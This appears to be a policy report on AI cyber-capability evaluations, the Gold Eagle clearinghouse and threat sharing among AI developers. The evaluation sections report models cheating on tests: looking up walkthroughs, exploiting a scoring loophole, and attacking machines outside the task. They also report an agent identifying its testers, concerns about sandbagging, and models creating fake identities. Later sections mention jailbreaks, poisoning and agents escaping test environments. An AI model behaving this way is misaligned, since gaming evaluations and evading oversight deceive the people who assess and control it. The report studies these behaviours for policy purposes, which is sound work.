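The amount of computing that evaluators allow can affect a model's score more than luck does. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, success rose by roughly the same amount each time the evaluators doubled the token budget. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling added the same amount, the model would gain about 5.4 percentage points per doubling and cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens, so it would stay below the threshold in a test limited to 10 million.

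The effect is largest on long tasks, which are also the most worrying. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

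Newer models also make better use of extra computing than older ones, so a low limit hides part of the progress between generations. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models they examined on AISI's puzzles were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. They want evaluators to report success as a curve over computing and to state the other settings. A low limit is still useful for studying trends. AISI uses 2.5 million tokens for its time-horizon trend because this keeps results comparable from year to year, and because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. However, results under a low limit are a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe to ignore.

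A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software it needs to pass commands to a computer and get back the results. A scaffold may also replace the older parts of a long record with a summary, so that the model can continue after its working memory fills up. AISI deliberately uses simple scaffolds, and acknowledges that stronger ones would improve the models' performance. Scores depend too on whether a model can try again and whether it learns if its answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts added about 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. In the cyber tests the models did learn whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

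Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. In the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI disabled them for the American closed models to measure underlying ability. A score without safeguards measures what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could do with the model, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. The difference is smaller for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards. Even intact, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

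Some scores are too high because the model got the answer in an unintended way. CAISI searched its old test records and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved a few puzzles from the public Cybench collection by looking up walkthroughs online. In another case, a configuration file that the models could open contained a flag by mistake. Automated scoring creates further loopholes. On CVE-Bench, a test of known vulnerabilities, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system counted that as a success.

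Successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's records, but attempts are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried forbidden shortcuts in some cyber tests, such as attacking machines outside the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. That review could be hard to fit into a government test of 30 days or less. Cutting off the internet would prevent some cheating, but AISI keeps internet access on because a human attacker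 would have it.

A model that recognises a test could also distort its score in the other direction by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI showed in April that such recognition is possible, when an AI agent it had put into one of its sealed test environments worked out AISI's name, who one of the operators was and part of the institute's recent research activity. The experiment gives reason for concern about sandbagging, but it did not measure whether the agent's performance changed, so it does not show that sandbagging has made any published cyber score too low.

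### Secret and published tests

The Cybench walkthroughs are a good reason to keep test items secret. Once a puzzle and its solution are online, a model may have been trained on them or may find them during the test. Secrecy also avoids the risk of helping attackers. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that includes some private tasks, and AISI keeps its puzzles private too.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though. A configuration error made one of AISI's cyber evaluations impossible to solve, and a model's persistent attempts to cheat on it set off a security alert. If nobody notices such an error, it lowers every model's score. A public benchmark has many users who may run into these errors. The developers of the public CVE-Bench published an updated version that closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the fixes for its private one.

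In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a testbed that shows how to keep test items secret and still publish most other details. Organisations submit a private dataset and a task, and NIST runs models on them in an environment closed to outsiders. Developers who volunteer a model learn how it compares with others without getting the data, so they cannot train on it. NIST plans to identify each model, dataset and task, and to publish the scoring method, the score and its uncertainty. EO 14409 does not require anyone to publish any of this.

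The testbed is a limited precedent for cyber benchmarking. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists its first tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scoring a model's answers about a hidden set of images is much simpler than running an AI agent for hours on a simulated network that it may try to get out of. NIST also has to run the model where the test data is held. If a frontier model runs only on its developer's computers, the test items would pass through those computers unless the developer agreed to another arrangement.

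Even so, the distinction between test items and test methods applies here too. Publishing the token limit, the number of runs, the tools and the state of the safeguards would not reveal any answers, and it would let outsiders judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or restrictive test conditions. CAISI has already written general guidance along these lines. Its February draft on automated benchmarks focused on transparency, validity and reproducibility, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026).

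The argument for hiding the threshold itself is that a developer that knew the exact cut-off could tune the version it submits to fall just below it. But if the cut-off is secret, developers cannot tell whether designation is likely, and outsiders cannot check whether officials applied the same cut-off to every company.

### What a threshold requires besides a measurement

Suppose officials agree that a model with a true success rate of 60% on The Last Ones should be covered and that one with a rate of 30% should not. They still have to decide how many successes in ten runs to require. A false alarm means designating the 30% model, and a miss means failing to designate the 60% model.

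| Successes required in 10 runs | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 0.01% |
| At least 3 | 62% | 1% |
| At least 4 | 35% | 5% |
| At least 5 | 15% | 17% |
| At least 6 | 5% | 37% |

Requiring more successes reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the best rule depends on how bad each error is. If the two kinds of model are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best rule requires five successes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule requires three. Mythos Preview's April result would lead to designation under the second rule but not the first. Officials cannot determine how much worse a miss is than a false alarm by running the test more times.

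Under EO 14409 as written, a false alarm does fairly little harm, because designation doesn't block a release and the developer doesn't have to offer access afterwards. A miss might deprive hospitals and utilities of weeks they could have used to patch their systems. This difference favors a low threshold, though the argument would weaken if customers or agencies began to treat designated models differently.

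Officials also need to decide what kind of attacker they are worried about. Someone who can retry without penalty doesn't need a reliable model. With a success rate of 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, for about $425 at the price of the Opus runs. If each failure risks alerting the defenders, reliability matters much more. "Any success" is a sensible rule for the first attacker and "at least half" for the second, but The Last Ones can't show which situation is more realistic because it has no defenders. The choice of token budget also depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, and results at low budgets about people with fewer resources.

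The choice of target matters just as much. A threshold based on The Last Ones protects organisations with weak security, such as the rural hospitals and community banks named in the order. No model so far would have reached a threshold based on fully hardened systems, including Astra, according to Irregular's evidence. Whether technical staff or political officials should make these choices is a separate question from how to measure a model.

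Finally, a threshold can stay fixed or rise as models improve. A threshold of one completed run on The Last Ones would have covered only Mythos Preview in April. By July it would also have covered Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI rated significantly below the frontier and whose weights Moonshot AI planned to publish that month. Officials could keep the threshold because the capability is as harmful as before, and accept that it will cover more models over time. Or they could raise it because early access to a new model gives defenders little advantage when attackers can already download a similar one.

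## Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Early access to a capable model improves security only once someone patches the flaws it finds. To help with this, Section 2(d) of EO 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the voluntary help of AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

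### Flaws, attacks and misbehaving AI systems

Organisations that share information about AI and security may share vulnerability reports, threat indicators or AI incident reports. A vulnerability report describes a flaw in software, and someone can write one before any attack takes place. A threat indicator is a sign of an attacker's activity, such as the internet address behind a break-in or the fingerprint of a malicious file. An AI incident report describes an AI system's own misbehaviour, such as models setting up fake identities during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July.

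One event can produce all three. For example, an AI agent on a routine coding task might break into another company's server through a flaw in the server's file-transfer program. The program's maintainer would need to know about the flaw. Other companies would need the addresses and log entries that could reveal a similar break-in, and the agent's developer would need to know that the agent went beyond its task. Vulnerability reports and threat indicators also need different handling. Few people should see a vulnerability report until a patch exists, but a threat indicator is most useful when many defenders get it quickly.

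Section 2(d) covers only vulnerabilities. In the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for "software vulnerabilities", discovers and validates them, and coordinates fixes and the distribution of patches. The section doesn't mention attackers' activity or AI misbehaviour. Many accounts describe the scope more loosely. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a project for sharing "AI cyber threat information", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "vulnerabilities and threats".

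The White House added to the confusion by promising defenders "threat and remediation information" in its launch statement. That phrase describes what Gold Eagle sends out, which could include a warning to hospitals that attackers are already using a certain flaw. It doesn't make Gold Eagle a place to report break-ins. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

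### Who runs it, and with what money

CISA and the Department of War contribute to Gold Eagle alongside the Treasury, but much of its infrastructure belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research and development centre. Such centres work for the government but must stay free of conflicts of interest, and generally can't compete with private companies. K&L Gates thinks the government chose SEI because companies are more willing to give sensitive information to such a centre. The firm also notes that the Department of War sponsors SEI, which can work for other agencies only under limited conditions, so the terms on which the Treasury directs its work may affect how the programme runs.

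The name "Gold Eagle" refers to two things. In July the White House used it for the whole clearinghouse, including the agencies and their partners. In August CISA used it for software that receives and validates vulnerability reports and removes duplicates. This double use probably explains some of the contradictions between published descriptions.

The White House credited "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies with helping build the system, but named none of them. Anthropic said it would take part. A senior official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help search for flaws.

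Gold Eagle has no statute of its own. The White House said the clearinghouse used the government's "existing authorities and resources", and some of those authorities are fairly clear. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites federal law that lets the agency receive information about security vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure. The law defines a security vulnerability broadly, as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. Companies that share information also rely on the liability protections of a 2015 law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

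The order provides no new money either. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and called the source of funding unclear. Staffing is another constraint. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to congressional hearing figures reported by MeriTalk. The agency has since resumed hiring, adding more than 200 people, and expects over 400 more. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, left in November (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

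### One flaw from report to patch

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the established way to handle a newly found flaw. The finder tells the maintainer privately, gives them time to write a patch, and publishes the details only when users can protect themselves. Publishing immediately would give attackers instructions before anyone had a defence, while telling nobody would leave the flaw for someone else to discover.

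When many products contain the same faulty code, a coordinator contacts all the makers and tries to keep them to one schedule. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team within SEI, has done this since 1988. Since 2020 it has used a web platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where finders, makers and coordinators can discuss a case. CISA's disclosure programme also uses VINCE. Finding and fixing the affected software can be a large job. According to CyberScoop, it took CISA and the private sector several months after hackers exploited the open-source logging tool Log4j in 2021.

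Suppose a bank's security team wants to use an AI model to scan an open-source library that reads image files. Both the bank's app and the scanners in many hospitals use the library. This hypothetical case follows the steps officials have described for Gold Eagle.

**Scanning.** Before scanning the library, the bank would like to know whether someone else is already doing so. The order tells the clearinghouse to prevent such duplication, but officials have not explained how participants will learn what others are scanning. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that such coordination "only works on the people inside the tent". Independent researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. She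 thought it more realistic for Gold Eagle to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

If a bank using an AI model finds a flaw in a software library that lets a specially made image take control of a machine, where it should report the flaw depends on which description of Gold Eagle is right. K&L Gates describes a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle inside VINCE, and an SEI representative told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the reports. The K&L Gates version has the best support. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, which summarises CISA's August announcement, describes Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel, and CISA tells people in its guidance to keep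 using VINCE for "traditional" disclosure. The bank could also bypass both and write to the library's maintainer, as Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, expects most finders to do.

**Removal of duplicates.** Several other companies may have found the same flaw. CISA lists deduplication among the software's functions, but how the software matches reports is not public. Comparing the text of reports is not enough, because two tools can describe the same mistake through different crashes, and similar crashes can have separate causes. If the software merges reports of two different flaws, the maintainer may patch one and never learn about the other.

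**Validation.** Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by triggering it on a test copy. CISA also lists validation as a function, and SEI plans to use automation and AI to analyse reports before they reach CERT/CC. Lorenc thinks false reports are becoming less of a problem, because organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that even Anthropic relies on people to validate the flaws its models find. Both can be right, since a person may still have to check each report even if few are false. It is unclear how many of Gold Eagle's reports a person will check.

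CERT/CC and CISA already share a method for ranking vulnerabilities, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts them by urgency without numerical scores. Gold Eagle may use it, but by late July the government had not published how the clearinghouse would set priorities. Intelligence agencies give the government an advantage in ranking because they know which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, but the government doesn't know each user's circumstances. For example, a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner that a bank would never have connected to the internet. Moussouris argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on prioritising updates depend on the organisation, so no central ranking can suit everyone.

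**Private notice.** A report that qualifies for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, where the maintainer learns of the flaw. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the goal is for the agency, the affected makers and the finder to disclose the flaw simultaneously. K&L Gates foresees conflicts with companies that have their own disclosure programmes and timetables. It is also unclear who besides the maintainer may see the report before a patch exists, and the hospitals want that access.

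Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the maintainer writes the patch, but Gold Eagle may offer more help. A senior White House official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said that "a team of industry and government engineers" was working to rank and fix flaws. The official did not specify how many engineers there are, who pays them, or whether they write patches for volunteer maintainers or only for large companies.

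**Distribution.** The maintainer publishes a new version of the library, but the bank's app and the hospital scanners still contain the old one. Their makers have to add the fix to their products, and the hospitals then have to install it. The order makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating this. In July its administrators were still creating a system to tell the affected organisations about flaws without the information leaking. Speed matters because hackers can now use AI to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches appeared on average seven days after exploits.

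Patching quickly can also cause harm. A November *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, attributed a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies to patches for flaws that AI had identified. It did not connect those patches with Gold Eagle. Still, the outages are a reason to measure a clearinghouse by more than the speed of its patches, since losing scanners to a bad update can hurt a hospital about as much as losing them to an attack.

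### When reports arrive faster than patches

AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step, and faster discovery alone can leave defenders with a longer list of flaws to fix. In a hypothetical example, maintainers receive 200 valid reports a week, each about a different flaw, and can patch 50. After ten weeks, the backlog is 1,500. If better models double the reports to 400 a week and maintainers still patch 50, the backlog after ten weeks is 3,500.

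A clearinghouse can help in two ways. The first is to spare maintainers duplicates and false reports, which gives them more time for patching. If this raises their output from 50 patches a week to 80, the backlog after ten weeks is 1,200 instead of 1,500, but it is still growing.

Good ranking can do more to reduce the danger. Suppose 20 of the 200 weekly flaws are dangerous. If maintainers pick flaws at random, they will patch about 5 of the dangerous ones each week and leave 15. If they know which flaws are dangerous, they can patch all 20, plus 30 minor ones. The backlog is the same size either way, but with good ranking it contains only minor flaws. Gold Eagle could therefore be worthwhile even if the number of unpatched flaws keeps rising, as long as its ranking is accurate and maintainers follow it.

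Far more flaws seem to be reported than patched. Moussouris wrote in July that maintainers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6%. The exact number is uncertain, because she also wrote that the dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since 22 May. Either count is a small share of the total, though maintainers may have patched some flaws without the dashboard recording it.

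There is much less public information about Gold Eagle's own work. The July launch statement said that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities but gave no numbers. The White House mentioned it again in a cybersecurity statement on 25 November, reported in EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. According to that report, Gold Eagle coordinates the search for flaws across critical infrastructure and expands companies' access to advanced models. Section 2(d) does not list access to models among the tasks, so the programme may have grown, or the statement may have combined Gold Eagle with other work under the order. The report does not give the number of flaws received, validated or patched, and no such figures appear to have been made public by early December.

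Moussouris had asked the government to measure patching rates, time to patch and how often flaws recur, and to do so from the start. Without figures from before July, it would be hard to credit Gold Eagle for even a good result in 2027, because AI tools for writing patches are also improving.

### A store of unpatched flaws

A database of serious, unfixed flaws could help an attacker choose what to exploit. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations separately if one break-in yields all their flaws. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about concentrating sensitive data in federal systems.

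The concern has some basis in recent events. Moussouris cites an incident in which keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in December the heads of several financial regulators had to answer questions in Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. Neither incident shows that anyone has accessed Gold Eagle's data, which may not be on Treasury or CISA computers.

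One reply is that such stores already exist. VINCE held unpatched flaws for years before Gold Eagle, and large software companies and AI developers hold them too. Gold Eagle adds to the risk mainly by bringing more flaws together. The danger also depends on how long each flaw stays unpatched. If maintainers fixed everything within a week, a thief in the invented example would get at most 200 usable flaws, many of them about to be patched. With the ten-week backlog, the thief would get 1,500. The government can reduce the damage from a leak by storing working exploits separately from the reports, or by deleting details once the maintainer has them. It has not disclosed whether Gold Eagle does either.

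### The NSA and the vulnerabilities equities process

Under Section 2(d), the Treasury consults the NSA about the clearinghouse. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as part of its intelligence work, and unpatched flaws are useful for that. A company might reasonably worry that a flaw it reports for patching will help American spies before it is fixed.

The US government has a procedure for this conflict, called the vulnerabilities equities process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds or obtains a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it for review. A board with members from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments, including the Treasury, then decides whether to tell the maintainer or keep the flaw secret for government use. It weighs the flaw's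 value for intelligence, police or military operations against how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA provides the secretariat.

EO 14409 doesn't mention this process, whose relevance to Gold Eagle depends on who finds the flaw. When the bank reports the image-library flaw, the government can't keep it secret on its own, because the bank can tell the maintainer directly. The NSA could at most use the flaw until the patch arrives, which would take longer if there were a backlog. But if government staff use an AI model to find a flaw, as the order's instruction to "discover" vulnerabilities allows, they may be the only ones who know about it, and officials could decide to keep it secret.

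Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the clearinghouse exists to get flaws patched and that the NSA does not run it. In July, the NSA (2026) also published guidance with CISA and foreign partners on how companies should set up disclosure programmes. However, K&L Gates notes that centres like SEI must fully disclose their affairs to the agency that sponsors them. SEI's sponsor is the Department of War, which includes the NSA.

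AI weakens the case for secrecy. The more easily other countries can find the same flaw with their own models, the less time only the NSA knows about it, and the greater the risk to American users while it stays secret. A public rule requiring Gold Eagle to send every validated flaw to the software's maintainer would answer most of the objection, but the order doesn't contain one.

### Overlap with CISA and industry

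Critics also doubt that the country needed another clearinghouse. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* called it "CISA with some extra bits". Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, an AI coding security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities. He wanted the government to restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry.

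Private programmes had also appeared in the weeks before the launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure for open-source projects, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chainguard's Athena, whose partners include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, organises the findings from scans, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. People who find vulnerabilities once had two or three places to report them. They now have more and may send the same report to all of them, so Gold Eagle could add to the duplication it is supposed to remove.

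CISA responds that Gold Eagle supplements existing work rather than replacing it. It says AI tools are producing more reports than VINCE was built to handle. Lorenc, who runs one of the competing programmes, hopes the programmes will agree on whom someone who finds a flaw should tell, and in what order. Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, thinks the clearinghouse could be especially useful to local governments and small infrastructure operators, which lack the staff to find and assess flaws themselves.

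The objection is strongest for the intake of reports, which CISA, CERT/CC and the private programmes already handled. It is weaker for ranking and distribution, because no private programme has the government's intelligence on attackers, and Lorenc himself says government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Many specialists also criticised the choice of the Treasury rather than CISA to lead, which these points do not justify.

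### Volunteer maintainers

Much of the code that banks and hospitals depend on is open source, and many of its maintainers are unpaid. They complain of a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports. Some are wrong and waste their time, but the accurate ones also create work, because somebody has to write and test a patch. A maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere who has time to fix only two flaws gains little from learning about 40 real ones.

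Gold Eagle could lighten this load by filtering reports and sending a patch with each one. It could also publicise patches that users have written for versions of a program that the maintainer no longer supports. Officials have promised open-source developers their "full support". But CERT/CC, which would handle many of the cases, may not have enough people either. Moussouris warns that without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst.

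She would rather have governments pay the maintainers, make commercial vendors legally liable for insecure software, and require those vendors to put a share of their profits into the open-source code they use. EO 14409 does none of this. Its only grant provision, Section 2(e), directs officials to look for money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection", which would produce more reports for the same maintainers to handle.

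## Threat and incident sharing among AI developers

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI models find in other people's software. Developers also learn about problems with their own models, such as a prompt that defeats a model's refusals, a criminal group that keeps opening new accounts, or an agent that has escaped its test environment. A rival with a similar model may well face the same problem. The best-documented channel for sharing this information is a private agreement among six companies.

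### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. Only member firms receive this information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six that the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named in testimony in June. They do not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

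The Forum describes the agreement's scope in Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members can share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** are ways to make a model unsafe or get past its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.
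- **Threats** are attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they operate and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Information about capabilities is the most commercially sensitive. A company that warns its rivals that its unreleased model has become much better at writing exploits also reveals how far its research has got. The agreement therefore restricts what recipients can do with the information. They may use it only to:

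- detect threats
- develop models safely
- prepare for incidents
- evaluate models
- improve safeguards
- do safety research
- write internal safety guidance
- monitor for misuse
- find weaknesses in their own systems

Suppose one member reports a jailbreak. Another member could test it on its own model and generate training data to close the gap. The agreement would not permit it to show customers the jailbreak as proof that the first company's model is unsafe. That breach would be visible, but it would be hard to prove that staff had used their knowledge of a rival's progress to plan their own products, because they can't forget what they know. The full agreement is not public, as the forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it.

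The first exchanges were fairly easy, with the Forum briefing researchers at other member firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and on OpenAI's threat reports. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had also exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. It said the exchanges had led to concrete security improvements, but didn't publish the number of reports, how many came from each member, or an example of an attack that a report had stopped. Its account is good evidence that members share some information, but reveals little about how much they withhold.

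The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to explore sharing with governments. It wants to keep this sharing separate from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to an authority after a specific kind of event. It argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. It also wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents, and deadlines that leave time to find the cause. Vague duties can lead to more trivial reports than officials can handle, but the rules the Forum prefers would also give its members fewer obligations.

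*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite approach. A developer would make a "national security case" for a frontier system before releasing it to the public. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the developer had claimed that users couldn't get past a certain filter, a single working jailbreak might require a report. Under the Forum's approach, the same jailbreak would probably go through the voluntary channel. The proposal would give officials earlier warning, but the Forum's objection fully applies to it, since developers would have a reason to make fewer and vaguer claims.

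### Information sharing and analysis centres

Other industries have shared threat information for decades through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). An ISAC collects reports from organisations in one industry, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. US financial firms founded one of the best known, the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged infrastructure industries to create such centres. FS-ISAC is a non-profit funded by its members.

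A bank that discovers a new phishing campaign can send FS-ISAC the attackers' internet addresses. The centre can pass these on without naming the bank, and other members can block the addresses before the attackers reach them. Reports carry a label showing how widely recipients may share them. Under the widely used Traffic Light Protocol, the labels run from TLP:RED, which limits a report to the people in the original exchange, to TLP:CLEAR, which allows anyone to share it.

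Banks have good reason to cooperate in this way, since criminals often use the same method against many of them and sharing an attacker's address reveals little about a bank's business strategy. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to New Trump AI Cybersecurity Executive Order*, Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security company Huntress, called ISACs the strongest precedent for the clearinghouse in EO 14409. They are a weaker precedent for the Forum's reports on capabilities of concern, because those reports describe a member's own product.

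The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would lead with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would share AI-related threat information across critical infrastructure sectors, serving power companies and hospitals as well as AI developers. It is unclear whether anyone has set it up. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the clearinghouse in EO 14409 "mirrors" the recommendation. But the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, deals only with software vulnerabilities, so it could replace only part of an AI-ISAC.

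### Why firms hold back

The Forum says that fear of regulatory penalties, legal liability and losing ground to competitors discourages sharing. Such risks can prevent an exchange that would help everyone. For example, two firms might each know about a different weakness that affects both their models. If a firm shares, it loses 3 and the other firm gains 5. Each firm would gain 2 overall if both shared, but each does better by withholding what it knows, whatever the other does.

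| | Firm B shares | Firm B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| **Firm A stays silent** | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by sharing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 3 by sharing. Silence is better for A by 3 in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had shared.

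Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks made a similar argument about EO 14409. He told SecurityWeek that a company has no real reason to reveal its model's weaknesses, except to gain the government's goodwill or some other political benefit.

The example leaves out that the same firms deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each firm shares until the other stops, and then stays silent for good. Let d be the chance that each exchange is followed by another. Continuing to share is worth 2 ÷ (1 − d) on average, while going silent brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when d is 0.6 or more. Six large companies that expect to work together for years could easily meet that condition. But a firm can respond to silence only if it notices it, and a developer may never learn that a rival found the same jailbreak six months earlier.

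### Three remedies

A sharing scheme can give access only to contributors, anonymise reports or get legal protection for those who share. To compare these remedies, suppose a firm's cost of 3 for sharing consists of 1 for staff time, 1 for legal risk and 1 for commercial harm, such as customers learning that its model has a weakness.

**Access only for contributors.** A silent firm now gets 0 even if the other firm shares. If p is the chance that the other firm shares, sharing brings 5p − 3 on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 60%. The rule doesn't make firms trust each other, so two suspicious firms will still stay silent.

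Firms can also cheat by contributing something worthless. If writing a trivial report lowers a firm's payoff by only 0.5 and still unlocks the other firm's report, the cheat gains 4.5 instead of 2, and the original problem returns. Someone has to judge the quality of contributions, which is difficult when only the contributor knows what it has left out. The rule can also harm the public. If a silent firm doesn't learn about a jailbreak, its model stays unsafe, and the people a criminal harms with that model had no say in the firm's decision to stay silent.

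If anonymising reports removes the commercial harm, a developer's loss from sharing falls from 3 to 2, but in a single exchange it still does better by 2 if it stays silent. Anonymity also works less well among six AI developers than among thousands of banks, because a jailbreak that depends on a quirk of one model identifies that model's developer. Removing the identifying details could make the report less useful to everyone else. Access to anonymous reports can still be limited to contributors if a central body knows who sent each report and doesn't tell the other members.

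A law that removes the legal risk also lowers a developer's loss from sharing to 2, but the developer still does better by 2 if it stays silent. The law doesn't reduce the staff time or commercial harm involved. With both anonymity and legal protection, the loss is 1 and staying silent is still better.

| Arrangement | Cost of sharing | When sharing pays in a single exchange |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3 | Never |
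| Anonymity or legal protection | 2 | Never |
| Anonymity and legal protection | 1 | Never |
| Access only for contributors | 3 | If the other firm is more than 60% likely to share |
| All three remedies | 1 | If the other firm is more than 20% likely to share |

Reducing the cost thus helps most when the firm also has something to lose by staying silent. This also holds for repeated exchanges, where reducing the cost from 3 to 1 lowers the required chance of another exchange from 60% to 20%. The amounts are invented, and a real firm may get some benefit from its own reports. For example, a disaster at one AI company could bring strict regulation or public distrust on all of them, which gives each firm a reason to help its rivals avoid one.

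### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

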